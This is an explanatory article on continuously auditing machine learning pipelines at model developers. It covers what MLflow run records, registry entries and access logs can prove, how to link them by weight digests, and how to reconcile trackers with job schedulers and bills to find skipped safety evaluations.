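# Continuous auditing of machine learning pipelines from experiment tracking and model registry logs

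## What continuous auditing is and how a machine learning pipeline works

Continuous auditing is a method in which auditors run automated tests of an organisation's controls at short intervals or on every event. Accountants developed it for large computer systems such as telephone billing. In a company that trains machine learning models, it can help auditors check whether the developer carries out its stated safety steps every time. Auditors can mostly use records that engineers already keep for their own work, which show what each training run did, how each model scored, who approved it and who opened the files.

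### Controls and how they fail

A control is a step meant to prevent or catch a failure. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, uses the word for any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and help the organisation meet its goals. A typical control for a model developer is a rule that no model version goes to outside users until its safety evaluation has finished and an authorised reviewer has approved the result.

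Such a rule can fail in its design or in its operation, and auditors test the two separately. The usual definitions come from the audit of company accounts, particularly *AS 2201*, a standard that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets for auditors of American listed companies. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if such people actually carried it out as designed over the period under audit.

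Suppose the developer evaluates a model in March, trains it further in April and releases it in May based on the March scores. If the written rule allows this, its design is at fault, because staff can follow it and still release a model that nobody has evaluated. If the rule requires a new evaluation after any further training and a team skipped it to meet a deadline, the design is sound but the operation failed. Logs mostly provide evidence about operation. Timestamps can establish that an evaluation came before a release, but people who understand evaluations must judge how well it could detect danger.

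The PCAOB also ranks ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking staff is never enough by itself. An automated test over logs is mostly inspection on a large scale. It moves towards re-performance when the auditor's program uses the recorded scores and approvals to work out again whether the release should have gone ahead.

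Under the accounting standard, a control can count as effective despite some deviations, which are failures to follow the control that an investigation has confirmed, because no system of controls gives absolute assurance. The auditor of a model developer, by contrast, asks whether the control was followed every time. A finance department that misses one approval in several hundred has probably not misstated its accounts, but the one model that was not evaluated may be the one that needed it. A developer that borrows the accountants' definitions therefore has to decide for itself how many deviations it will tolerate, and any number but zero is hard to defend for the release of its most capable models.

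### From a yearly sample to a test of every case

Auditors have traditionally tested controls in cycles and on samples, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much a sample can miss. Say a developer promotes 400 model versions in a year. (A promotion is a change in a version's status that clears it for a further stage, such as internal use or release.) For four of the 400, staff skipped the safety evaluation. An auditor who arrives once a year and draws 25 versions at random will draw none of those four with probability

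(375 × 374 × 373 × 372) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.77.

With a sample of 60, the chance of missing all four is still about 52%. A program that tests all 400 finds the four if the records are complete and accurate, and it can find each within a day or so of the promotion.

The idea of replacing the yearly sample goes back to AT&T Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. Vasarhelyi and Halper (2018), in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems*, a reprint of their 1991 paper, described the Continuous Process Auditing System, or CPAS, which the laboratories developed for the company's internal auditors. Those auditors faced large real-time systems that left no paper to inspect. A few years later Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, set out the mechanics. Copies of the ordinary management reports travelled over a network to an audit workstation, where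 software extracted figures from them: how many bills were due to go out, how many a serious data error had held back, how many dollars the issued bills came to. Vasarhelyi called these direct measurements metrics. The software then checked relationships that ought to hold between them, which he called analytics. The one for billing, in dollars, was roughly

billed = invoices received − items that failed the data checks ± change in invoices held back.

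If the two sides differed by more than a set threshold, an alarm went off. Tests that an auditor normally performed once a year now ran daily, and in principle the auditor had to step in only when there was an exception. An exception is a case that an automated test has flagged as breaking a rule but that no one has looked into yet.

Vasarhelyi acknowledged that the method probably costs more to start than a traditional audit, because somebody has to describe the whole system to the audit software and keep that description current. He also doubted that most organisations had the data and experience to set sensible alarm thresholds at the outset; they would have to learn them by running the system. He distinguished reading a system's reports from placing audit modules inside the system. The modules would let auditors see far more, but they intrude on the system and can slow it down. CPAS read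 reports instead, and an audit that reads the logs of a machine learning pipeline takes the same approach.

The method has since become part of general guidance. The first edition of the IIA's *Continuous Auditing* focused on monitoring transactions. The IIA issued the current, third edition under its longer title on September 25, 2025, replacing one from 2015. The third edition describes a move from periodic evaluations of a sample to ongoing evaluations of "larger samples", and includes analysis of entire populations as one technique among several, so it does not require testing every case. Model developers can test every case more easily than a telephone company could, though, because even a busy developer promotes far fewer model versions than the number of calls a telephone company bills in a day.

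### Who runs the tests

When management runs the same tests on its own work, the practice is called continuous controls monitoring (the IIA calls it continuous monitoring). Suppose a nightly script lists each version released without a finished evaluation. If auditors run the script and report the results to the board, they are doing continuous auditing. The engineering team that owns the release process could run the same script and fix the problems it finds, which would be continuous controls monitoring.

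A gate is an automated control that blocks a promotion until its conditions are met. Monitoring and auditing check afterwards whether the gate worked and whether anyone bypassed it.

The IIA advises internal auditors to do more of their own testing where management monitors little, and to reduce duplicate tests where management's monitoring is comprehensive. In the second case, auditors examine the monitoring itself: what anomalies it found, whether management fixed them and kept them from recurring, and how well the company controls changes to the monitoring software. If a developer's engineers already watch every promotion, checking those change controls may be more useful than writing a second copy of the nightly script, because one unnoticed edit to the script could hide every later failure.

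Auditors usually describe these roles with the IIA's Three Lines Model. The first line does the work and owns its risks. The second line, which includes compliance and risk management, monitors those risks and challenges the first line. The third line, internal audit, gives the board independent assurance about the other two.

At a model developer, the researchers and engineers who train and release models belong to the first line. It is less clear where a safety team belongs, and a recent revision of the Three Lines Model has not made it clearer. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, the updated model replaced the earlier paper on July 8, 2026. In risk commentator Norman Marks's account of the 2020 text, second-line functions oversee the first line, whereas the new text has them provide "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge" (Marks, in *Is Risk Management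 a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*). Marks prefers the new wording but objects that it lets in almost anyone, and that an information security department seems to sit in two lines at once because it both operates controls and advises on them. A safety team that builds the evaluations, runs them and then advises on release is in the same position. For the audit, the team's label matters less than keeping the people who test whether the evaluation took place separate from the people whose job it was to run it.

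### One model's path through the pipeline

Vasarhelyi illustrated the auditing of a long process with the billing of long-distance calls, which he followed through seven steps, from the arrival of magnetic tapes to the printing of bills. What an auditor counts changes along the way, from tapes to datasets, then to messages and call-minutes, then to dollars, and finally to bills and customers. The same difficulty arises in a machine learning pipeline, the sequence of steps that turns data into a model in use. A dataset becomes a run, then a file of numbers, then a catalogue entry. Developers arrange the steps differently, but their pipelines broadly share the same outline.

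A machine learning pipeline begins when staff gather text, code, images or practice tasks, filter out what they do not want, and save the result as a fixed version of a dataset. The record of this step is the dataset's version entry, ideally with a digest, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents and that changes if the contents change.

The next stage is a training run, in which a program feeds the data to the model in batches and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors or raise a reward score. Developers make many such runs and abandon most of them. An experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights and Biases, stores an entry for each run, called the run record. Developers keep these records partly because of problems with notebooks, the interactive documents in which many models are first developed. *It Comes in Notebooks*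 (2026), an interview study of practitioners who turn prototypes into working pipelines, found that results in notebooks end up scattered across code cells and file versions. Three participants had therefore added trackers to their automated pipelines, and one of them valued having a record of every experiment's parameters and outcome. This evidence comes from only a few engineers, who wanted the records to compare and reproduce experiments. An auditor has to work with whatever the engineers chose to log.

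During a long run, the program periodically saves the weights to a file, called a checkpoint, so that engineers can resume after a crash or go back to an earlier state. The storage system records when each checkpoint was written, and the run record usually lists it among the output files. Checkpoints matter to an auditor because a single run may produce dozens of them, each with different weights and possibly different behaviour, and people often say "the model" without specifying which one they mean.

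To evaluate the model, staff load one checkpoint into a test program and give the model tasks. Some tasks measure ability and others measure danger, such as whether the model will help a user break into a computer network. The tracker can store the evaluation as another run, and its record should identify the checkpoint and the test set along with the scores.

The next step is sign-off, in which one or more people read the scores and decide whether the checkpoint may proceed, possibly with conditions. The record is an approval with a name and a time, in a ticketing system or the model registry. This step is the most likely to leave no record, since the decision can be made in a meeting. The PCAOB recognises that documentary evidence may not exist for some controls, in which case the auditor relies on inquiry and observation, the two weakest kinds of test.

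Once a model version is approved, somebody promotes it in the model registry, which is the catalogue of model versions with their status, approvals and origin. A checkpoint may have entered the registry well before this point, but promotion changes its status, for example from "candidate" to "released", and the registry's history records that change. If there is a gate, it acts at this step.

In the last step, serving software loads the weights and the model starts to answer requests. A deployment record shows which version went live and when. The access log records which account read, changed or deleted what, so it can show which accounts opened the weights file. Engineers keep monitoring the model after deployment, but they do so to check quality of service. Practitioners in *It Comes in Notebooks* compared current outputs with those of previous weeks to catch a gradual decline, and sometimes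 had little more than user feedback to rely on. An auditor of safety steps will learn less from these monitoring logs than from knowing which version was running.

Few models go through these stages just once and in order. A checkpoint that does badly in its evaluation goes back for more training, which produces a new checkpoint that nobody has evaluated. A developer may also let its employees use a version weeks before the public can, so one version may go through sign-off and promotion more than once, under different rules each time. The auditor therefore has to check that the events happened in the right order, as well as that they happened at all. If the registry shows a promotion at 11:00 on a Tuesday and the tracker shows the evaluation finishing at 14:00 the same day, the control failed even though no records are missing.

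## What the four kinds of log record

An auditor who compares a promotion at 11:00 with an evaluation that finished at 14:00 is relying on timestamps from two different sources. In MLflow, the registry's server records when a version's entry last changed, while the script that runs an evaluation supplies the evaluation's times. Before using any field, an auditor therefore needs to know who or what wrote it, whether it was required, and whether anyone could have changed it since.

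The answers depend on the product. MLflow is open-source software, and its published *REST API* lists the requests that a program can send to an MLflow server and the fields in each one. Companies can run the server themselves or rent a managed version from a cloud provider such as Databricks. The basic rules on overwriting are the same in both, according to Databricks' *Log Batch*. An auditor has to work through the same questions again for Weights and Biases, or for a cloud registry such as Amazon SageMaker, because each vendor decides what users may change.

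### Run records

A tracker stores only what a program sends it. That program is usually the researcher's training script, which opens a run, logs some values and closes the run. MLflow's introductory example does this in four lines and logs a "score" of 100 without any model or data, and the tracker would still store a normal-looking entry. Researchers can also turn on automatic logging with a single call at the top of the script, which according to MLflow captures settings, metrics and models for the libraries it supports. Researchers then have less to remember, but they still decide whether to include the call, and a script with no logging calls leaves no run record.

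The parts of an MLflow run record follow different rules once a script has written them:

| Part of the run record | Example | What users can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | learning rate, name of the test set | Nothing; the server rejects a different value |
| Metrics | training loss, evaluation score | Add further values, but not overwrite old ones |
| Tags | user name, "reviewed" | Overwrite or delete them, even after the run ends |
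| Status, end time, run name | "FINISHED" | Update them |

MLflow stores the name of the person who started a run as a tag. It has deprecated its separate user field and directs developers to the tag instead. An auditor checking who ran an evaluation is therefore relying on one of the easiest parts of the record to change.

The times are only slightly more reliable. The script sends the start time, the end time and the time of each metric as plain numbers, and the documentation describes no check against the server's clock. *w.experiments*, the reference for Databricks' Python client, lists the start time, user and tags of a new run as optional. A researcher who evaluates a model on Thursday could enter Monday, and a wrong clock on the machine could cause the same error by accident.

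Metrics are harder to falsify later but easy to misread. Suppose an evaluation measures how often a model helps with harmful requests. The script logs a rate of 0.31 at 10:00. Someone then adjusts the grading and logs 0.02 under the same name at 10:05. The tracker keeps both values, but an ordinary request for the run returns only the latest, 0.02. To see 0.31, the auditor has to request the metric's full history. If two values have the same timestamp, MLflow returns the higher one. This is cautious when the metric is a rate of harmful answers, but it makes the model look safer when the metric is a rate of refusals.

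Users can also delete a run. The delete request contains only the run's identifier, so it can't record a reason. At first MLflow only marks the run as deleted, and a user can restore it, but searches leave out deleted runs unless the program requests them. Searches also return at most 1,000 runs per page by default, so an audit program that doesn't fetch the later pages will miss the rest. The Databricks download button downloads at most 100 runs. These defaults suit a researcher browsing recent work, but an auditor who claims to have tested every case has to override them.

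Some gaps are accidental. If an error occurs while a script is sending a batch of values, the server may store only part of the batch. The script receives an error message, but if it has no code to handle the error, the log can be missing a score from an evaluation that did take place.

### Evaluation results

An evaluation run records each score as a metric, which consists of a name, a number and a time. MLflow adds optional fields for the model's identifier, the test dataset's name and the dataset's digest. If these are blank, the metric doesn't show which checkpoint produced a score of 0.02 or which questions were used. Databricks' managed version of MLflow makes every field of a metric optional, including its name and value. A metric also has no field for the number of tasks or the number of attempts per task, though the script's author can choose to log these as parameters.

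A more detailed kind of record covers individual answers. MLflow can keep a trace, which records one request to a model and the steps that followed, and attach assessments to it. An assessment holds a grade, the reasons for it and its source, which is a user name if a person gave the grade or the judge's name if another language model did. When someone revises a grade, MLflow can add a new assessment and keep the old one, marked as no longer valid. Unlike tags, assessments can keep a history this way, so an auditor can see that a grade changed from "harmful" to "harmless" and read both sets of reasons. But users can also delete assessments, which removes that history.

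An audit needs a record of the grading program as well as the grades. MLflow calls this program a scorer, and its server assigns each registered scorer a version number and a creation time. If an auditor re-runs a March evaluation without specifying a version, MLflow uses the newest one, which the team may have written in May. The result may then differ from the recorded score even though nobody did anything wrong. Test sets can also change, because users can add, update and delete questions. If the script logged a digest of the test set with the score, the digest would reveal the change.

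The invented record below comes from the evaluation of a model before release. We use "proves" on the assumption that the server software works properly and that nobody has edited its database directly. The second condition depends on how the developer protects its logs.

| Field | Value | Supplied by | What it proves | What it merely asserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | 7c1e… | Server | The server opened this entry | – |
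| User (tag) | l.moreau | Script or a later editor | – | Moreau ran the evaluation |
| Start and end | Monday, 09:10 to 11:40 | Script | – | The evaluation ran at these times |
| Status | FINISHED | Script or a later editor | – | The evaluation completed |
| Test set (parameter) | cyber-misuse-3 | Script | Nobody has changed this value since the script wrote it | The script used this test set |
| Harmful-help rate (metric) | 0.02 | Script | Someone sent this number to the tracker | The model earned this score |
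| Model identifier | m-41 | Script (optional) | – | The score belongs to this checkpoint |
| Dataset digest | 9b0d… | Script (optional) | – | The questions were these exact ones |
| Safety review (tag) | passed | Script or a later editor | – | Somebody reviewed the result |

Most of the last column is probably true in a well-run company, since researchers need accurate records for their own work. The auditor can check some of it by computing the digest of the stored test set and comparing it with the logged one, or by running the checkpoint again to see whether the score is close to 0.02. To check the review tag, the auditor would have to find the reviewer, because there is nothing to recompute.

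### Registry promotions

A program must give a model name and the location of the weights to register a model version in MLflow. The registry sets the version number and creation time, and the program cannot choose either, so these fields are better evidence than a run's start time. Version numbers rise by one with each registration, so a gap in the sequence needs an explanation.

The link to a run is weaker. MLflow makes the run's identifier optional, so a version can enter the registry without any connection to the tracker. Nor does the entry contain a digest of the weights. If somebody replaces the file at the recorded location, the registry will look the same as before. (How an auditor ties a version to the weights that staff actually evaluated is a matter of joining several records.)

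MLflow has no dedicated field for approval. An entry's "status" field shows only whether the entry itself is pending, failed or ready, so a "ready" version may never have had a safety review. Teams generally record approval in one of three ways. They can set a tag on the version, and MLflow's registry guide suggests "validation_status" with the values "pending" and "approved". They can point an alias, a movable name such as "champion", at the version that should serve users. Or they can move the version to a stage such as "Staging" or "Production".

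None of these records who approved the model. A tag consists of a name and a value, an alias consists of a name and a version number, and setting either one again overwrites the previous value. If an engineer moves "champion" from version 11 to version 12 on Tuesday, then finds a problem and moves it back on Wednesday, the alias looks the same on Thursday as it did on Monday, although version 12 may have answered users' requests for a day. A change of stage leaves slightly more evidence, because the server updates the time at which the version's metadata last changed. But there is only one field for this time, so a later correction to the description would overwrite the time of the promotion.

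The only account MLflow records for a model version is the one that created it. This is a design choice, since MLflow records which account last changed a guardrail, and when. Guardrails are automated checks on traffic between users and a model.

A managed registry can add a step for requesting changes. In Databricks' *List transition requests*, each request to move a version to another stage includes the time and the username of the person who made it, so the auditor can see who asked for the change. The list covers only open requests, however, so an auditor who arrives after the decision needs another source for its outcome. Another remedy is to collect changes as they happen. MLflow can use a webhook to send a message to an outside address whenever a chosen event occurs, and a program that stores these messages builds up the history that the registry overwrites. Users can switch off or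 delete the webhook, so the auditor should check that it was running throughout.

How far an auditor can trust an "approved" tag also depends on who could have written it. According to MLflow's guide, role-based permissions are available only with a managed service or a similar backend. On a plain open-source server, an auditor should assume, until the developer shows otherwise, that anyone who can reach the registry can mark a model as approved.

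For the model in the example above, the registry might hold this:

| Field | Value | Supplied by | What it proves | What it merely asserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | assistant, 12 | User, then server | The registry issued number 12 for this name | – |
| Created | Monday, 15:02 | Server | The entry dates from this moment | – |
| Created by | release-bot | Server's login system | This account made the entry, if the server enforces logins | The right person was behind the account |
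| Source | folder "ckpt-9000" | User | – | The weights there are the ones staff evaluated |
| Run identifier | 5d08… | User (optional) | – | This run produced the weights |
| Stage | Production | User's request, which the server applied | Someone put the version in this stage | The promotion followed the rules |
| Last updated | Tuesday, 11:00 | Server | Some metadata changed at this time | The change was the promotion |
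| Validation status (tag) | approved | Anyone with write access | – | A reviewer approved the version |

The developer's rule requires an evaluation and an authorised approval before release. The only evidence of approval in this record is one editable word, with no name or date, so the auditor would have to look for the decision in a ticketing system or ask for it.

### Access logs

Run records and registry entries have fields for who created something and sometimes for who changed it, but none for who read it. That information comes from access logs, which the storage service, the cloud platform or the tracker's own server writes as it handles each request. A useful entry gives the account, the action, the file or record affected, the time and whether the request succeeded. The service takes the time from its own clock, so the person making the request cannot set it as a researcher can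 set a run's start time.

Access logs give an auditor of safety steps information that the other records lack. They can show which account wrote to a weights file after its evaluation, which accounts opened a test set before training began, and whose credentials deleted a run. MLflow's deletion request has no field for the requester's name, so unless the server or the platform logs the requests it receives, the auditor can see that a run is gone but not who deleted it.

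Their main weakness is incomplete coverage. Logging every file read costs money, and on many storage services the customer has to switch it on. Cloud platforms also don't record who opens a file on a researcher's own disk. According to Databricks' *The Run object*, a run's output files go to a folder on the local machine unless someone sets another location.

The account in the log may also belong to an intermediary. An MLflow server can create a temporary download link signed with its own credentials, so that users don't need their own storage permissions. The link works for five minutes by default, and the file goes straight from storage to the user. The storage log will then normally attribute the download to the tracking server. To find the person, the auditor has to match that entry with the server's own record of who asked for a link, if the developer keeps one. With shared accounts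 such as "release-bot", the developer also needs other records to identify the person, because an access log can only prove that somebody used an account's credentials to read a file at a certain time.

### How complete the records are in practice

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, describes the ideal audit trail in *Model Development Audit Trails* as a comprehensive and unalterable record of who changed what, when and why, from datasets to deployment decisions. The page lists MLflow as suitable software, but a default installation falls well short of this ideal, as its tags and aliases show. The institute warns that keeping such a trail takes discipline and may need custom development to connect a company's tools.

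Evidence on what teams actually log is thin. The closest study is by Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*. They collected 85 projects from GitHub, the code-sharing site, that used at least one of 20 libraries for "responsible AI". These libraries measure, for example, whether a model treats demographic groups differently, or limit what it can reveal about any one person in its training data. The projects called the libraries 5,733 times, and 89.3% of the calls concerned privacy. The researchers then looked at whether the projects logged the results. From 2,937 logging statements they drew a sample of 340 and classified each by hand:

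| What the statement logged | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric (mostly debugging and general messages) | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

None of the classifiable statements logged a fairness, privacy or explainability metric, although the projects were computing such metrics. One credit-risk project saved its fairness scores to a separate spreadsheet, where a program that reads only the tracker would not find them. An auditor who finds no score in the logs should therefore ask whether the team kept it elsewhere before concluding that nobody measured it.

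Foalem and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, and the responses support their finding. Of the 22 who replied, 21 agreed that logging fairness metrics matters for an audit. When asked what they record themselves, 20 chose standard performance measures such as accuracy, and none chose measures of whether a model treats similar individuals alike. One respondent blamed a lack of commitment from the organisation's leaders.

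These figures are weak evidence about a large AI developer. The projects are public code repositories, and the survey, run in early 2024, got 22 replies from 2,735 email addresses (0.8%). More than half of the respondents were researchers. Only 33 of the 340 sampled statements used MLflow or Weights and Biases, and most of the others used Python's general-purpose logging tool. Even if none of those 33 logged a responsible-AI metric, up to about 9% of all such tracker statements could plausibly do so. The study also counted lines of code, and one line inside a loop can write thousands of log entries. Its "security and safety" category covers encryption libraries, so it doesn't show whether developers log tests for dangerous abilities. Even so, engineers at large developers, like those in the study, log what helps them debug and compare models and leave out other measurements unless somebody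 requires them.

It also matters when teams start logging. The engineers in *It Comes in Notebooks* who added trackers did so on the way to production. The researchers call the wider pattern "oversight debt". In a notebook, a person looks at each result and decides whether to go on, so nobody has to build a record or an automated check until that person leaves the process. One participant kept an audit trail that linked each prediction to the data behind it. Another, who handled sensitive client data, considered it essential not to store any information. The researchers interviewed 13 practitioners, all in Europe, between December 2024 and March 2025, and found them through their own networks and social media. The participants worked in ordinary technology, health and finance settings, but companies that train the largest models may well track experiments from the first day.

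If a team added its tracker late, the missing runs are the early ones, in which researchers chose the data and rejected alternative models. An auditor should ask when tracking became compulsory for each team and compare that date with the date of the team's oldest model still in use. If the model is older, the lack of tracker records for its first evaluations does not show whether they took place.

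## Linking the records into one history for each model

The evaluation record and the registry entry in the two invented examples above have no value in common. The evaluation is of a model called m-41, in run 7c1e…. The registry entry is for version 12 of "assistant", in the folder "ckpt-9000", with a link to run 5d08…. Both may concern the same weights, and someone on the team could probably confirm this from memory. But a program can't establish it from these two records, and an auditor can't rely on a colleague's memory when reporting to the board.

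The auditor needs the model's lineage, the recorded chain from data and code through training runs to a model version. In *MLOps with Microservices*, Cordeiro Ferreira, Trapmann and van den Heuvel (2025) describe building a system that spots unusual behaviour at sea. They write that a metadata store and a model registry together make lineage easier to track. This works only if both contain a value that identifies the same weights.

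### Why names fail and digests work

A join key is a value that a program uses to match rows in two tables. Each set of weights should have one key that no other set shares. Names are unreliable keys because people reuse them. A team may have three checkpoints called "assistant-final", a training program may overwrite the folder "latest" every few hours, and an alias such as "champion" is meant to be reassigned from one model version to another.

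Version numbers aren't a reliable way to link records, even though the registry issues them. A version number identifies a registry entry, and someone can replace the weights behind that entry. An engineer can also register the same weights twice, as versions 12 and 13, and a company with separate registries for testing and production may have a version 12 in each. Staff often evaluate a checkpoint before they register it, so the evaluation record can't include a version number. Run identifiers exist by then, but one run can save dozens of checkpoints, so the identifier alone doesn't show which one staff evaluated.

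A digest avoids these problems because it depends only on the file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The evaluation and release programs can compute it on different machines, months apart, and get the same result if the contents are the same. Two different files could share a digest, but the chance of this happening by accident among n files is roughly n²/2²⁵⁷, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁶ for a million checkpoints.

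Large models usually come as many files, so the program computes a digest for each one, writes the file names and digests into a sorted list (a manifest), and then computes the digest of the list. Reading a terabyte of weights at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, which is tolerable once per evaluation or release.

The program that loads the weights should compute the digest from the data it loads. If an evaluation script computes the digest of the file in a folder but then loads an older copy from a cache, the record will contain the digest of weights the script did not evaluate. The program should log the digest as a parameter, since MLflow rejects later changes to parameters. In MLflow's registry, the digest has to go into an editable tag. This is acceptable for an audit as long as the developer keeps the weights file, because anyone with the file can compute the digest again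 and detect a false tag.

If an engineer saves identical weights in a different file format, the digest changes and the audit program flags a harmless exception. A digest also doesn't show how similar two models are, since changing a single weight produces a completely different digest. To learn that one checkpoint came from another, the auditor needs a record that contains both digests, such as a training run that logs the digests of the checkpoint it started from and the one it saved.

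### One model from Monday to Friday

With a common key, the program can arrange the records as an event log. *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, by Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, points out that such a log lets an auditor reproduce the history of any transaction. According to *Business Process Mining for Internal Fraud Risk Reduction*, by Jans, Lybaert and colleagues, each row need only refer to an action and a case, and preferably also to a person and a time. For a model developer, the case is one model version, and each row also needs the digest of the weights.

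The invented log below is for version 13 of "assistant". The developer requires a safety evaluation of every model before release. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small dataset, to adjust particular behaviour.

| Time | Action | Actor | Weights digest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 18:20 | Training run saves its last checkpoint | r.okafor | a41f… | Tracker |
| Wednesday, 15:30 | Safety evaluation finishes | l.moreau | a41f… | Tracker |
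| Thursday, 20:05 | Fine-tuning run, which started from a41f…, saves a new checkpoint | r.okafor | e7c2… | Tracker |
| Friday, 10:15 | Reviewer signs off, citing Wednesday's scores | d.lindqvist | None given | Ticket for "assistant" |
| Friday, 11:00 | Status changes to "released" | release-bot | e7c2… | Registry |

A program that matches these rows by name finds nothing wrong, because "Assistant" was evaluated on Wednesday, approved on Friday at 10:15 and promoted 45 minutes later, in the right order. A program that matches by digest checks whether the digest of the promoted weights is among those of the evaluated weights. The only evaluated digest is a41f…, but the registry promoted e7c2…, so the log contains no evaluation of the weights that users received.

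This could have happened without bad faith. Okafor may have fine-tuned the model to fix a formatting fault without Lindqvist hearing about it. The sign-off is the weakest row because the ticket gives only a name. If the ticketing system filled in a digest automatically, the mismatch would appear whichever checkpoint Lindqvist had in mind, because a41f… would not match the promotion and e7c2… would not match the evaluation.

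The program builds this history backwards from the promoted digest. It finds the run that saved those weights, reads which checkpoint that run started from, and repeats the search for that checkpoint until it reaches a run that began from scratch. In this example, it goes from e7c2… to Thursday's run, then to a41f… and Monday's run. It then adds the evaluations, tickets and registry changes that belong to each digest.

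Putting all these records under one case can hide a real failure. Version 13's history now includes an evaluation, but it was an evaluation of the parent. A program that drops the digest column and checks only for an evaluation row would count version 13 as evaluated. A similar mixture of levels raised false alarms when Jans, Lybaert and colleagues studied purchase orders. They treated each line of an order as a case, but managers signed and released whole orders. In three of 10,000 cases, goods seemed to arrive after a signature but before the release that should have followed it. All three had an earlier release, and the extra signature could have come from a change to another line of the same order.

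### Adapters, merges, compression and prompts

Thursday's fine-tuning is an easy case because it produced a complete new set of weights. A team can instead train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the serving software loads on top of the original model. The original file keeps the digest a41f…, so a test that checks only this file would pass the fine-tuned model. The records therefore have to include the digest of every file the software loads.

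Engineers also merge checkpoints by averaging their weights, hoping to combine, for example, one model's skill at programming with another's more reliable refusals. The merged model may behave differently from either parent, even if both did well in their evaluations. The lineage should record every parent and its share of the average, but an evaluation of a parent shouldn't count as an evaluation of the merged model.

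Quantization is harder to handle. It stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which cuts memory use to about a quarter and makes the model cheaper to run. The digest changes completely, even though engineers want the model to behave the same. If a developer evaluates the 16-bit model and serves the 4-bit one, a strict test will flag every release. The simplest remedy is to evaluate the 4-bit model. Otherwise the developer needs a written rule on when results carry over, and a conversion record with the input digest, the program version, its settings and the output digest. If the conversion gives identical output each time, the auditor can repeat it and compare the results. A match shows that the 4-bit file came from the evaluated one, but a test is still needed to find out whether the two behave alike.

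A change around the weights causes the opposite problem, because the behaviour can change while the weights digest stays the same. Users rarely deal with the weights alone. The developer places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation, and may run a safety filter that blocks some requests or answers. Suppose that nobody fine-tuned the model on Thursday. Instead, after complaints about refusals, an engineer raised the harm score at which the filter blocks an answer from 0.5 to 0.9. Comparing the digests of all the parts reveals the change:

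| Part | Evaluated on Wednesday | Running on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | a41f… | a41f… |
| System prompt | 30bb… | 30bb… |
| Filter program | 77d0… | 77d0… |
| Filter settings | 5e19… | c915… |

The developer can put these parts into a manifest and use its digest as the key for the whole system. A different overall digest shows that something changed, and the digests of the individual parts show what. Harmless changes to text should not change the digest. For example, many system prompts include the current date, so the program should compute the digest from the template before the date is inserted. If another team runs a filter as a remote service, that team can replace the filter without changing any file in the manifest. The service should therefore report its version with each response, and both the evaluation program and the serving software should log it. The developer's rules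 determine which of these changes require a new evaluation, and the developer should write them in a form that the audit program can test.

### Finding missing records

A join by digest can compare only the records that exist. Thursday's fine-tuning is in the log because Okafor's script called the tracker. Without that call, the backward search would have stopped at e7c2…, a set of weights with no recorded run behind it. The audit treats a digest with no matching run as an exception, so it would still catch a missing training run behind a promoted model. It would miss an unlogged run whose weights never reached the registry, even if staff used those weights every day.

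To find such runs, the auditor reconciles the tracker with sources that its users do not control, much as Vasarhelyi compared the amounts billed for telephone calls with the amounts received for billing. One useful source is the job scheduler, which assigns work to the company's machines. Researchers can leave the tracker out of a script, but they usually can't use a large cluster unless the scheduler starts a job and records the account, machines and times. The computing bill covers machines rented outside the scheduler. Serving endpoints, the network addresses at which models answer requests, provide a check at the end of the pipeline, because the serving software can report the digest of the weights it has loaded.

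The figures below are invented and cover one week. An accelerator-hour is one hour's use of one of the chips that train and run models. For simplicity, each job should have exactly one run in the tracker.

| | Jobs | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bill | – | 52,000 |
| Job scheduler | 412 | 51,400 |
| Scheduler jobs with a matching tracker run | 398 | 47,900 |
| Scheduler jobs without a tracker run | 14 | 3,500 |
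| Billed time outside the scheduler | – | 600 |

The auditor looks into the 14 unmatched jobs. Nine crashed before the script reached its first logging call and used 100 hours in total. Three prepared data and used 400 hours. The other two were training jobs that used 3,000 hours, and the tracker has no record of either. Those two account for 86% of the unmatched time, so it makes sense to start with the largest jobs.

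The auditor has to match the work job by job and trace the remaining hours to particular machines and accounts, because comparing only the totals can miss short runs. A 1% tolerance on the week's bill amounts to 520 accelerator-hours. Fine-tuning a model on eight chips for five hours takes 40, less than 0.1% of the bill, and a run that short may be enough to weaken the model's refusals. The 600 hours outside the scheduler could contain fifteen such runs. Matching is easy if every script logs its scheduler job number. Otherwise the program has to compare accounts, machines and overlapping times, and it will make some mistakes.

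The auditor should also check that entries in the tracker match activity in the other logs. If the tracker shows a safety evaluation of a large model, but the scheduler shows no job at that time and no endpoint received the test questions, somebody may have typed in a score without running the evaluation. The auditor also compares the digest on every live endpoint with the list of promoted digests. If one of nine live endpoints has a digest that was never promoted, the company is serving a model that bypassed its release process.

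Small differences often have ordinary causes. A job may run past midnight on the last day of the week, a bill may include idle machine time, or the scheduler may restart an interrupted job under a new number while the tracker continues the old run. An auditor should identify these causes once and account for them in the program, so that staff don't have to explain the same gap every week. The method depends on the sources being independent. If one platform team can edit the tracker, the scheduler's log and the usage figures, agreement among them is weaker evidence. The method also misses any work that none of these systems records.

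### Checking the order of events with process mining

Once the histories are reasonably complete, the auditor can use process mining, a group of methods for analysing event logs, to check whether each history followed the intended path. Process discovery reconstructs the paths people took from the log. Conformance checking compares each recorded path with a model of how the process should run. Its main result is fitness, a measure of how well the log and that model agree.

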